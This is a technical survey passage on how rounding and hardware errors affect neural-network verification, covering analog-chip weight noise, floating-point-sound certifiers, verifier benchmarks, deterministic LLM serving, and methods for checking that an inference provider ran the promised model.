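The earlier example shows why random tests miss these cases. Suppose the input of Euclidean length 10 consists of 1,024 equal values of 0.3125, which sum to 320. If every weight is off by 0.0016 in the harmful direction, the output changes by 0.0016 × 320 = 0.51, enough to erase the margin of 0.5. With independent random errors, most of the effects cancel, and even σ = 0.01 gives a typical change of 0.1.

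Such a chip may be so unlikely that no factory would ever produce one. If the worst of the 100,000 random chips tested reaches 88.77%, then we can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 in 100,000 chips from the same distribution would do worse. This claim depends on the noise model. Yan and colleagues assumed independent errors, but noted that manufacturing defects can affect neighbouring cells or a whole chip in similar ways. In the example, an error with σ = 0.01 that is identical in all 1,024 cells would give the output a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 0.1. Calibration might remove some of this shared error, but a test with independent noise would not reveal it.

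*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later summary from the same research group, accepts that the worst case may be too rare to be a practical design target. It proposes using a low percentile instead, such as the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips exceed. This standard is reasonable for many products, but it still allows 1 chip in 100 to do worse, which may be too many for a medical device.

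Reducing the worst-case accuracy loss can make programming much slower. To limit the loss to 5 percentage points in three of the smaller networks, Yan and colleagues had to tighten the error limit from 0.03 to between 0.003 and 0.009. Training on the worst errors raised LeNet's worst-case accuracy to 98.26%, but ResNet-18 reached only 34.84% on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues describe a way to save programming time by applying write-verify only to the weights whose errors would do the most harm. A weight's size did not predict this harm well. Yan and colleagues conclude that manufacturers may need to test every programmed chip for safety-critical uses, because testing a random sample could miss a dangerous one.

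### Certificates that allow for weight errors

A verifier can treat the weights as uncertain, much as it does the inputs. The two-neuron network from the first section has hidden weights of 1 or −1, and its margin at the input (0.5, 0.3) is 0.6. If each hidden weight can be wrong by up to ε, each score can change by at most ε(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.8ε. The margin is then at least 0.6 − 1.6ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.375.

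If each input also varies by up to 0.05, interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.4 − 1.5ε. At ε = 0.03, the error limit Yan and colleagues used, the margin is at least 0.355, so the certificate holds for every chip within that limit. The certificate assumes that a digital circuit subtracts the two scores exactly.

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao et al., 2020) develops this kind of certificate for deeper networks. The method keeps the input fixed and replaces each ReLU after the altered layer with linear upper and lower bounds. It then searches for the largest ε that leaves the margin positive. A version for errors in several layers uses interval bounds.

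The experiments used fully connected networks with up to 10 layers. The table shows results for a 10-layer digit classifier. It also shows the size of the weight changes in an attack that altered one layer and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to about 94%.

| Altered layer | Certified limit for each weight | Largest change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
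| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

The certified limit falls by a factor of about 4,000 between layers 10 and 7, but the attack size falls by less than half. So most of the decline probably comes from bounds that get looser with each layer, not from a real increase in sensitivity. All four limits are below the 0.03 in Yan and colleagues' study, although the two studies may scale weights differently.

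Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, give a direct formula. If only the weights of one layer before the last can change, the margin between classes i and j changes by at most

ε · ‖z‖₁ · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁ · P.

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs to the altered layer, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. P is a product with one factor for each layer in between, and each factor is the largest sum of absolute weights going into a single neuron in that layer. In the two-neuron example, ‖z‖₁ is 0.8, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁ is 2 and P is 1 because there are no layers in between, so the formula again gives 1.6ε. In a deep network P can be enormous, so the bound still holds but is often too loose to be useful. Tsai and colleagues also extend the analysis to errors in every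 layer and use it to train networks that tolerate larger changes.

Better software may not fully overcome this difficulty. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that uncertain weights make exact verification harder in the worst case. A network without ReLUs or other non-linear functions is easy to verify when its weights are fixed, because its output is a linear function of the input. When the weights are uncertain, the equations contain products of unknowns, since weights multiply values that depend on other weights. Wurm showed that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if each weight can vary only within a very small range. The MILP methods used for ordinary networks cannot express these products exactly.

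Verifiers can still calculate safe outer bounds. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) bounds the outputs of all networks whose weights and biases lie in given ranges. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) formally verifies analog circuits whose properties vary because of manufacturing. Polynomial zonotopes are sets described by polynomials, so they can keep some of the products that linear methods lose. The aim is to replace long random simulations with a proof that covers every circuit within the assumed variation, though not circuits outside it.

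### Statistical certificates for one chip

Another option is to test the finished chip and certify how often it makes mistakes. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) measures a group of different analog accelerators on one set of data, then uses a separate set to choose an accelerator and a confidence threshold. It fixes both choices before using a third set to produce the certificate. In use, the chip runs each input once and accepts the answer only if its confidence is above the threshold.

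Certification needs separate data because the chosen accelerator may have done well on the selection examples partly by luck, so reusing them would make the estimated error rate too low. If the accelerator accepts 3,000 fresh, independent test inputs and gets none wrong, its error rate on accepted inputs is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

This method needs neither a model of the noise nor bounds propagated through every layer, so it can work for networks too large to verify. But it certifies an average over inputs like those in the test, whereas a robustness certificate covers every input in a region. An attacker who chooses the inputs can make errors much more common than 0.1%. The test result also applies only to the chip as it was when tested, so the operator needs to repeat the test as the cells drift and after reprogramming them.

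## Verifying the program that runs

Digital rounding is easier to include in a proof than analog noise, because the number format limits the size of every error. To verify the floating-point program, a verifier has to bound the rounding in the deployed network as well as in its own calculations. Many tools account only for their own rounding, so their proofs still apply to an ideal network computed in exact arithmetic.

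### A Lipschitz check with an allowance for rounding

After finding counterexamples to the ordinary Lipschitz check, Murray built a certifier that accounts for the rounding behind them. Increasing the Lipschitz constant L would not have worked, because the check requires a margin above L·ε, which shrinks to zero with ε, while the rounding error stays about the same size. To cover an error of 0.000001 at a distance of 10⁻⁸, L would have to increase by 100. At ε = 0.2, that increase would add 20 to the required margin, and the check would reject almost everything.

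Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The certifier works through the layers in order. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of a layer's weights, |W| is the matrix of their absolute values, and n is the number of inputs to each neuron.

1. Bound the size of the numbers. The input has Euclidean length at most r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε anywhere in the region. After each ReLU layer the length is at most ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖, where r is the bound for the previous layer.
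2. Rule out overflow. The error model fails if a result is too large for the format, so the certifier checks that no product or sum in the layer can reach the largest finite number.
3. Bound the deviation D, which is how far the layer's computed outputs can be from the ideal ones. It starts at 0 because the input is exact, and each layer changes it to

 D_new = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)·D + κ‖|W|‖·r + u‖b‖,

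 plus a minute term for numbers close to zero. The factor κ is about (n + 1)·u when n·u is small.
4. Convert the deviation into a bound E on the error in the margin, once for x alone and once for the whole region.
5. Issue a certificate only if, for every competing class,

 computed margin at x > L·ε + E at x + E over the region.

The first part of the formula for D is the error carried over from earlier layers, and the rest is the error the current layer adds. Each layer's overflow check uses the previous layer's deviation, so the certifier has to alternate between steps 2 and 3.

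The last condition needs the error bound E twice because L applies only to the ideal network. To compare the deployed network's margins at x and a nearby x′, we switch to the ideal network at x, use L to bound how much its margin changes between x and x′, and then switch back to the deployed network at x′. Each switch adds an error of up to E.

For the two-neuron network from the first section, u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32 and κ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. At ε = 0.29999999, the two error bounds add up to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, but the ideal margin exceeds L·ε by 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the new check does not issue the certificate that the old one would. At ε = 0.2, the margin exceeds L·ε by 0.2, and allowing for the errors does not change the result.

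The formula also detects the biases that Murray used to produce false certificates. In the altered MNIST model, 128 neurons each receive an extra 1,000,000, so r is at least 11 million in the last layer. Multiplying r by κ, which is about 0.0000077 there, gives 87 before the last layer's weights are applied. The certifier issues no certificates for any of the three altered models at their standard distances. It also rejects every counterexample that Murray found for the unaltered models.

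### Safe norms and measurements

All these bounds depend on spectral norms, which the certifier must never underestimate. A simple upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, but on Murray's models it was 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer. Multiplied over the layers, that error would have made every certificate impossible.

Gram iteration gives a closer bound. It replaces a matrix A with AᵀA, whose spectral norm is the square of A's, and takes a root at the end. In the two-neuron example, the true norm is √2 (about 1.414) and the Frobenius norm is 2. One round lowers the bound to 1.682, and a second lowers it to 1.542. Tobler and colleagues ran this procedure in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 model. Murray runs the large multiplications in FP64 and adds a proven bound on their rounding error,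 which reduces the time for the whole model to 19.5 seconds.

The allowance assumes the worst case in every layer, so it can be much larger than the actual error. Before deployment, a developer can tighten it by running the same weights in FP64. The certifier then replaces the worst-case deviation at x with the measured distance between the FP32 and FP64 results at x, plus a small proven bound on the FP64 run's error. It also replaces r with the size of the intermediate results in the FP64 run, plus the most that a change of ε could alter them. Because the certifier adds a proven bound to each measurement, the final certificate still covers the whole region.

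### The cost in certificates

Murray tested six networks in FP32: the three earlier image models, one network for HIGGS (a particle-physics dataset), and two for EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each version of the check certified.

| Model | Ideal network | FP32, worst-case allowance | FP32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
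| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The share of certified inputs fell by at most 6.1 percentage points on five models and by 27.2 points on CIFAR-10. The share of CIFAR-10 images that were both certified and correctly classified fell by only 19.0 points, because some of the lost certificates were for misclassified images. Measurements recovered about half of the loss, whether or not misclassified images are counted.

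The CIFAR-10 model lost more points than the 62-class EMNIST model because its inputs were longer relative to ε, the distance to be certified. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while L·ε grows with ε. A CIFAR-10 input was on average about 207 times as long as its ε, against 35 times for EMNIST, so the average allowance was slightly larger than L·ε on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of it on EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST model has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.2 points. Width does have some effect. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points, although measurements kept it to 1.4 points or less.

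In FP64, the allowance did not reduce the number of certificates. In FP16, the certifier issued none. It rejects any network in which n·u reaches 1, and CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs give 1.5. However, Murray's model assumes that the running total is also in FP16. With the FP32 accumulators that AI chips normally use, n·u for 3,072 products would be about 0.0002. A certifier that modelled these accumulators might therefore do much better, and Murray lists this as future work.

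### What the machine-checked proof covers

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from stated assumptions. The only new assumptions are standard facts about spectral norms. The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python, and it has not been proved to implement the theory correctly. Murray audited it and confirmed that its basic calculations reproduce the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on three models, but a mistake in the Python could still produce a false certificate.

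The theory must also match the program that runs the network. The error bound holds for every order of addition, but the Rocq proof covers only a fixed, sequential order. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small FP32 results with zero, which breaks one of the theory's assumptions. The experiments therefore used a simple single-threaded CPU program instead of TensorFlow. An extension of the theory covers TensorFlow's behaviour with almost no loss in FP32, but so far only on paper.

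### ERAN's floating-point modes

ERAN, an older verifier from ETH Zurich, can also account for rounding in the deployed network. GPUPoly, its GPU version of DeepPoly, widens every product by one step of the number format in each direction and rounds the sums outwards. It can run in FP64 to certify an FP64 network or in FP32 to certify an FP32 network. GPUPoly's developers say that the guarantees in both modes hold in whatever order the network adds the numbers.

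The FP32 mode is much less useful, because accumulated rounding in the verifier's own intervals adds to the allowance for the network's rounding. For a fairer comparison, Murray modified GPUPoly to calculate in FP64 while allowing for FP32 rounding in the network's products. The modified version leaves out most of the rounding in the network's additions, so it is not sound for FP32, but the omission can only increase its score. The table gives the percentage of test images that were certified and correctly classified.

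| Model | Murray, ideal network | Murray, FP32 with measurements | GPUPoly, ideal network | GPUPoly, modified for FP32 | GPUPoly, original FP32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

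GPUPoly scored higher than Murray's certifier on the ideal CIFAR-10 network, but its score fell by more than 90% once it was modified to allow for rounding error. Murray attributes the difference to where each tool adds its rounding allowance. GPUPoly adds one to every product in its analysis, and these compound through wide, deep networks, whereas Murray's certifier adds a single allowance to the final margin. The certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 for the modified GPUPoly on a data-centre GPU.

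GPUPoly had one advantage in the comparison, since it had to certify a smaller region around each image. But all of these networks had been trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which suits Murray's method because it relies on one global constant.

### Networks as C programs

Another approach is to write the network as a C program and check it with a software verifier, a tool engineers use to find bugs in code such as device drivers. The C code fixes the number format and the order of operations, so the verifier can analyse the exact function the program computes. It can also handle operations that Murray's theory excludes, such as activation functions that round.

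Manino and colleagues tested this approach with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs. A typical program lets the input be any number in a given range, runs the network, and calls an error function if the output breaks the required property. The verifier has to prove that no input leads to this call, or find one that does. One of the simplest programs checks that a ReLU returns 0 for any input up to 0.

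The benchmark measures correctness as well as speed, because Manino and colleagues established the right answers in advance. For functions with one input, they often tried every possible FP32 value. They designed other networks so that the answer followed from the construction. About half of the programs are safe. Eight tools had 15 minutes of processor time for each program:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
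|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the incorrect answers were false alarms about safe programs, which waste engineers' time but do not let a faulty network pass. PeSCo's ten errors were more serious because they declared unsafe programs safe, and they made up more than a quarter of its "safe" verdicts. ESBMC solved the most programs without making a mistake. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they tested its published competition version unchanged.

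The tools did best on programs that contained a single layer, solving 42% of them on average, compared with fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. The largest network had about 170,000 parameters. ESBMC succeeded mostly on tiny networks, such as those with layers four neurons wide.

### Mathematical functions in C

The C standard does not fix the exact result of most functions in its mathematical library, such as the exponential, so the same program can give slightly different answers with different libraries. A verifier that has no definition of the exponential may also have to rely on an assumption about what the function returns.

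Manino and colleagues therefore added the code of two real libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, to the 180 programs that call such functions. With MUSL, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no incorrect claims and gave nearly as many correct answers as before. Their definite answers fell sharply, from 169 to 57 for CBMC, because most of the earlier ones had been wrong. Other tools did worse. CPAChecker went from no definite answers to 27, most of them incorrect. Including a library's code removes the ambiguity about what the program computes but gives the verifier more code to analyse. The resulting proof applies only if the deployed program uses the same library.

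The benchmark has helped tool developers find bugs. An earlier version of it revealed a fault in ESBMC that had caused the tool's 2022 and 2023 versions to give many incorrect "safe" verdicts. On the new benchmark, ESBMC's 2023 version made 295 mistakes and its 2024 version made none. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong. The 2026 version solved only 114, with no mistakes.

Manino and colleagues also translated some problems from the neural network verification competition into C. For 206 of the 208 properties that verifiers had shown to be false, at least one known counterexample still worked in C. This agrees with the evidence that rounding seldom changes the answer for networks that nobody has tampered with, but they did not look for new counterexamples to properties that the verifiers had proved.

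### Rounding inside MILP and interval solvers

A verifier can put rounding error into the equations for each neuron, a middle option between verifying a bit-exact C program and making a single allowance on the margin. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and Yin, 2024) does this with a tool called FMIPVerify, which builds an abstract network whose intervals account for the rounding errors, then checks that network with mixed-integer programming. In general, such an encoding replaces a computed sum s with any real number between s − e and s + e, where e bounds the rounding error. The solver then searches all the inputs and allowed errors together for a wrong answer.

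Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies floating-point ReLU networks considerably better than MIPVerify does. According to Murray, however, they tested it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. The solver can also make its own rounding errors, as MIPVerify's did in Zombori and colleagues' attack, and a better model of the network does not by itself prevent them.

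Interval constraint solvers avoid that weakness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents one called JET, which runs on GPUs. JET assumes that a counterexample exists and uses this assumption to narrow the intervals forwards and backwards through the network.

The two-neuron network shows why the backward step helps. At ε = 0.2, forward intervals were inconclusive, putting h₁ between 0.4 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. A counterexample needs h₁ ≤ h₂, so both must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Because x₂ is at least 0.1, keeping h₁ = x₁ + x₂ at or below 0.6 requires x₁ ≤ 0.5, and keeping h₂ = x₁ − x₂ at or above 0.4 requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. The only remaining point is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.1, where h₁ is 0.6 and h₂ is 0.4. This contradicts h₁ ≤ h₂, so no counterexample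 exists. When narrowing is inconclusive, JET splits the input region in two and tries again.

JET models the ideal network, so its careful rounding protects only against the solver's own errors. It is also slow and solved only two of the nine problems in Tsao and Talbot's test.

### Testing verifiers for soundness

Those nine problems came from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark for catching incorrect verifiers. Each network encodes a logical formula, and a counterexample exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The designers choose the formula, so they know whether a counterexample exists. For example, the neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁) represents the clause "x₁ or not x₂". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron's output is positive only when the clause is false. To rule out values between 0 and 1, other neurons compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only at x =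 0 and x = 1.

The competition's verifiers usually begin with a quick search for counterexamples, which Tsao and Talbot turned off to test the proof methods alone. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN classified two networks as safe although they had counterexamples. PyRAT, a verifier that can round safely on CPUs but not on GPUs, made the same two mistakes on a GPU. With safe rounding on a CPU, it made none but solved only one problem in the five minutes allowed.

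In the official 2025 competition, with the search on, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark. Finding a counterexample early can thus hide a fault in the proof method. The search doesn't help when it misses a counterexample that exists, which is when users depend most on the proof. Nine problems are too few to estimate how often this happens. The benchmark is also unusually sensitive to rounding, because its counterexamples are isolated points that even a tiny error in a bound can exclude.

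Passing such a test is evidence of soundness only for the ideal network. NeuroCodeBench tests claims about one particular program. Neither covers networks like those of Szász and colleagues, which give different answers depending on the machine that runs them. Murray did not test the certifier on these networks, but it would probably refuse to certify them because its bound covers every order of addition.

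### Verified compilation

A proof about C code or a network's graph applies to the machine instructions only if compilation preserves what was proved. A verified compiler would come with a proof that, for every input, the compiled network gives the same output as the original, or one within a stated error. Chen and colleagues found that networks compiled with three ordinary compilers agreed with the originals on test images, which is a much weaker guarantee.

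*TorchLean* (2026) covers part of this path. It lets a developer define a network in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, in a style similar to PyTorch. The developer can then use the same definition to run the network and prove properties of it, with explicit rules for finite-precision arithmetic. This avoids the unverified conversion from the trained model to the file most verifiers read. If an outside tool produces a certificate, Lean checks it against the same definition, so users don't have to trust the tool.

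*TorchLean* has not verified the low-level kernels it can call, so a kernel that rounds differently from the formal rules could still break the guarantee. Proving two kernels equivalent is hard even at small sizes. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms agree for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

### The remaining gap

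The methods differ most in how closely they model the program and how large a network they can handle.

| Method | What it models | Largest network tested | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray's certifier | FP32, with each operation rounded separately | About 4.2 million parameters | The Python program, and that the kernels fit the error model |
| ERAN's GPUPoly | FP32 or FP64, in any order of addition | About 2.3 million parameters in Murray's tests | The verifier's code and its rounding rules |
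| Software verifiers | One C program, bit for bit | About 170,000 parameters, mostly unsolved | The verifier, the mathematical library and the C compiler |
| FMIPVerify | Rounding errors as intervals | About a tenth of the size of Murray's networks | The MILP solver and the error bounds |
| JET | The ideal network, with safe rounding in the solver | Small SAT-ReLU networks solved | The solver's code, and that the deployed network behaves like the ideal one |

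None of these verification methods covers the kernels that production systems normally use. A bound that holds for every order of addition still holds when the batch size or core count changes, as long as the kernel multiplies the same numbers and rounds in the standard way. Winograd convolutions, tensor cores and fused operations each break at least one of these conditions. Bit-exact verification of integer networks avoids the problem of addition order, but it still works only on small networks.

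Murray lists fused operations, hardware-specific kernels and low-precision accelerators as future work. *TAO* (2025) addresses the same obstacles by not requiring exact agreement. It lets each machine use its own kernels and accepts a result if every operation stays within a set tolerance. This checks a completed calculation and does not prove a property of all inputs.

None of the evaluations described here includes a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Murray's theory does not yet cover attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, or the exponentials, normalisation and skip connections that transformers also use. Size is another obstacle, since a language model with 7 billion parameters is about 1,700 times larger than the biggest network Murray certified. Murray cites Lipschitz certificates for billion-parameter models, but these assume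 real arithmetic and so apply to the ideal network.

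## Reproducible execution and checks on what was run

A developer can make the server always add numbers in the same order, rather than trying to write a proof that covers every order. Anyone with the same setup can then repeat a run exactly.

### Fixing the order of addition

The order in which a kernel adds numbers normally changes with the batch size, so the server needs batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order the same. Most operations in a language model act on each number separately and need no change. Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three that add numbers together: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

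Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires the sum of their squares. A batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several in turn, and the order of additions within each sum stays the same. If there are only a few tokens, the kernel leaves some cores idle instead of splitting the sums.

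In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into tiles, and one core computes all the sums in a tile. With tiles of 128 × 128, an output of 1,024 × 1,024 uses only 64 cores, fewer than a large GPU has. When an output is this small, a standard library may change how it adds, so Thinking Machines Lab compiles one configuration and uses it for every matrix size.

Attention is harder because the kernel has to split the sum. A model that writes one token at a time adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and a single core would take too long over a long text. For 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, it makes three full pieces and one of 232, so the boundaries fall after tokens 256, 512 and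 768 however busy the server is.

The server also has to cut long prompts in consistent places, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains for SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Suppose SGLang can process 8,192 tokens at once, and two users each send a prompt of 6,000 tokens. By default, it would take the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the first prompt's length would determine where it cuts the second. In deterministic mode, it cuts only at multiples of the piece size. If the piece size is 2,048 tokens, it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the other 144 for the next round.

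### The cost of a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much deterministic execution slows inference. The test ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on one GPU with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The standard version of vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard version.

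According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer than its normal mode on average, and 24% to 46% longer with its two faster attention kernels. The deterministic mode always produced only one distinct output in tests where the normal mode produced up to 18. LMSYS still recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

In January 2026, *LLM-42*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reported that the same mode reduced SGLang's throughput by 24% to 36%. The loss was greater when only some users needed reproducible answers, because every request in a batch goes through the same kernels. With 11 requests running, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only 415 if one of the requests had to be deterministic. On a busy server receiving 18 requests per second, the mode raised the median response time from 2.84 seconds to 10.6 seconds.

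### Generating first and checking afterwards

*LLM-42* proposes a way to avoid most of this cost. The server generates text with its ordinary fast kernels, then checks the tokens in a fixed order before it releases them. With a window of four tokens, the process works as follows:

1. The server starts from a confirmed token and generates three candidates at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
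2. The same model processes the confirmed token and the three candidates together. This pass always has the same size, so the kernels always add in the same order.
3. If the pass produces the same three tokens, the server releases them along with a fourth that the pass has also computed. If the pass first disagrees at the second candidate, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the pass's own token and discards the third.
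4. The server replaces the intermediate results it stored during fast generation with those from the pass, so that earlier rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

Every released token therefore matches the fixed-order calculation, and each pass confirms at least one new token. The method works with most standard kernels because, for a given batch size, they treat every position in the batch alike. One common way of summing results across GPUs treats positions differently, so the system has to use another.

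A mismatch discards everything after it, so longer windows lead to more recomputation. The server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with windows of 32 tokens and 46% with windows of 256. Short windows make poor use of a GPU, so the system checks windows from several requests together.

In the test with 11 requests, one of which had to be deterministic, this approach produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. These speed tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model. The prototype pauses all requests during each check and can't reuse stored results when several prompts begin with the same text.

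### Reproducing a result on another GPU

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of GPU with the same software. The guarantee in *LLM-42* probably has the same limit, since it relies on the manufacturer's kernels, which can add numbers in a different order on another chip.

Yuan and colleagues make rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, without fixing the order of operations. Running everything in FP32 does this but takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 but is probably not much faster, because the arithmetic is still in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between batch sizes and GPU configurations, but neither it nor full FP32 guarantees identical answers.

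*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library that gives identical bits on different GPU models. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can compute the entries of the result in any order, but it must add the products within each entry from first to last. RepOps also includes its own versions of functions such as the exponential, so every GPU computes them the same way. It works only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time.

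For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, RepOps took 58% longer than ordinary FP32 on an A100 and 218% longer on the smaller T4. For the 8-billion-parameter version, RepOps took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. If FP32 takes twice as long as BF16, the larger model would run with RepOps at about a quarter of its usual BF16 speed.

| Method | Same result at every batch size | Same result on another GPU model |
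|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| *LLM-42* | Yes, for requests that ask for it | Not guaranteed |
| LayerCast | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| RepOps | Yes | Yes, in FP32 on a single GPU |

### Checking a provider's answers

Customers who use a model on someone else's server can't see which program produced the answers they buy. The provider could run a 4-bit copy of the promised model to save money, add hidden instructions to the prompt, or make an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that prevented its servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A proof about the promised model does not cover any of these cases.

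Anyone who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. This takes less time than the original run, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. If both sides use the same deterministic setup, the results must match exactly. If the GPUs or kernels differ, the checker has to allow for rounding differences.

Token-DiFR, the first of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, also covers randomly sampled text. Most serving software samples by adding random noise to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a checker with the same seed can add the same noise. Each token's score is the checker's highest total minus its total for the token the provider chose. For example, if the checker's totals are 12.40 for "Queens" and 12.38 for "New" and the provider chose "New", the score is 0.02,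 which rounding could explain. A score of 3 would be much harder to explain. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares that average with those of honest servers.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The researchers scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. With at most 300 tokens, Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit weights. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, in which the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens were stored in 8 bits.

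Allowing for differences between honest servers can hide small changes. The detection threshold must exceed the scores of every honest server, so adding a second type of GPU to the honest group can raise it. Karvonen and colleagues treated both A100 and H200 servers as honest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The standard score failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the checker and provider had matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both. A score that gave more weight to rare large differences also restored detection on mixed hardware.

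Someone has to decide which differences count as honest. Running the same model with a different software library produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit storage, so Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from the honest group.

Sharing seeds requires the provider's cooperation. At temperature 0, sampling uses no random noise, so customers can check open models without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could run the promised model only for requests at temperature 0 and use a cheaper one for the rest.

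### Fingerprints of the calculation

A checker needs fewer tokens if the provider also sends some of the model's intermediate results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less. It compresses the positions and values into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the values and compares their exponents and significands with those in the record.

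Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 mismatched exponents out of 128. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatches. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, including when the provider used BF16 instead of the promised FP32. They warn that small prompt edits or light retraining are much harder to detect. 8-bit floating-point numbers and BF16 also differed so little that telling them apart reliably might require identical hardware and kernels.

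Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the intermediate results with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between them. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Mixed hardware also increased the amount of data it needed. Detecting the 8-bit storage in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a score of 0.999 took 0.28 bytes per token when both sides had H200s, but 7.25 when the provider had an A100.

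Neither kind of fingerprint can show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the answer with a small model, then run the promised model once over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR can detect this because it tests the choice of each token.

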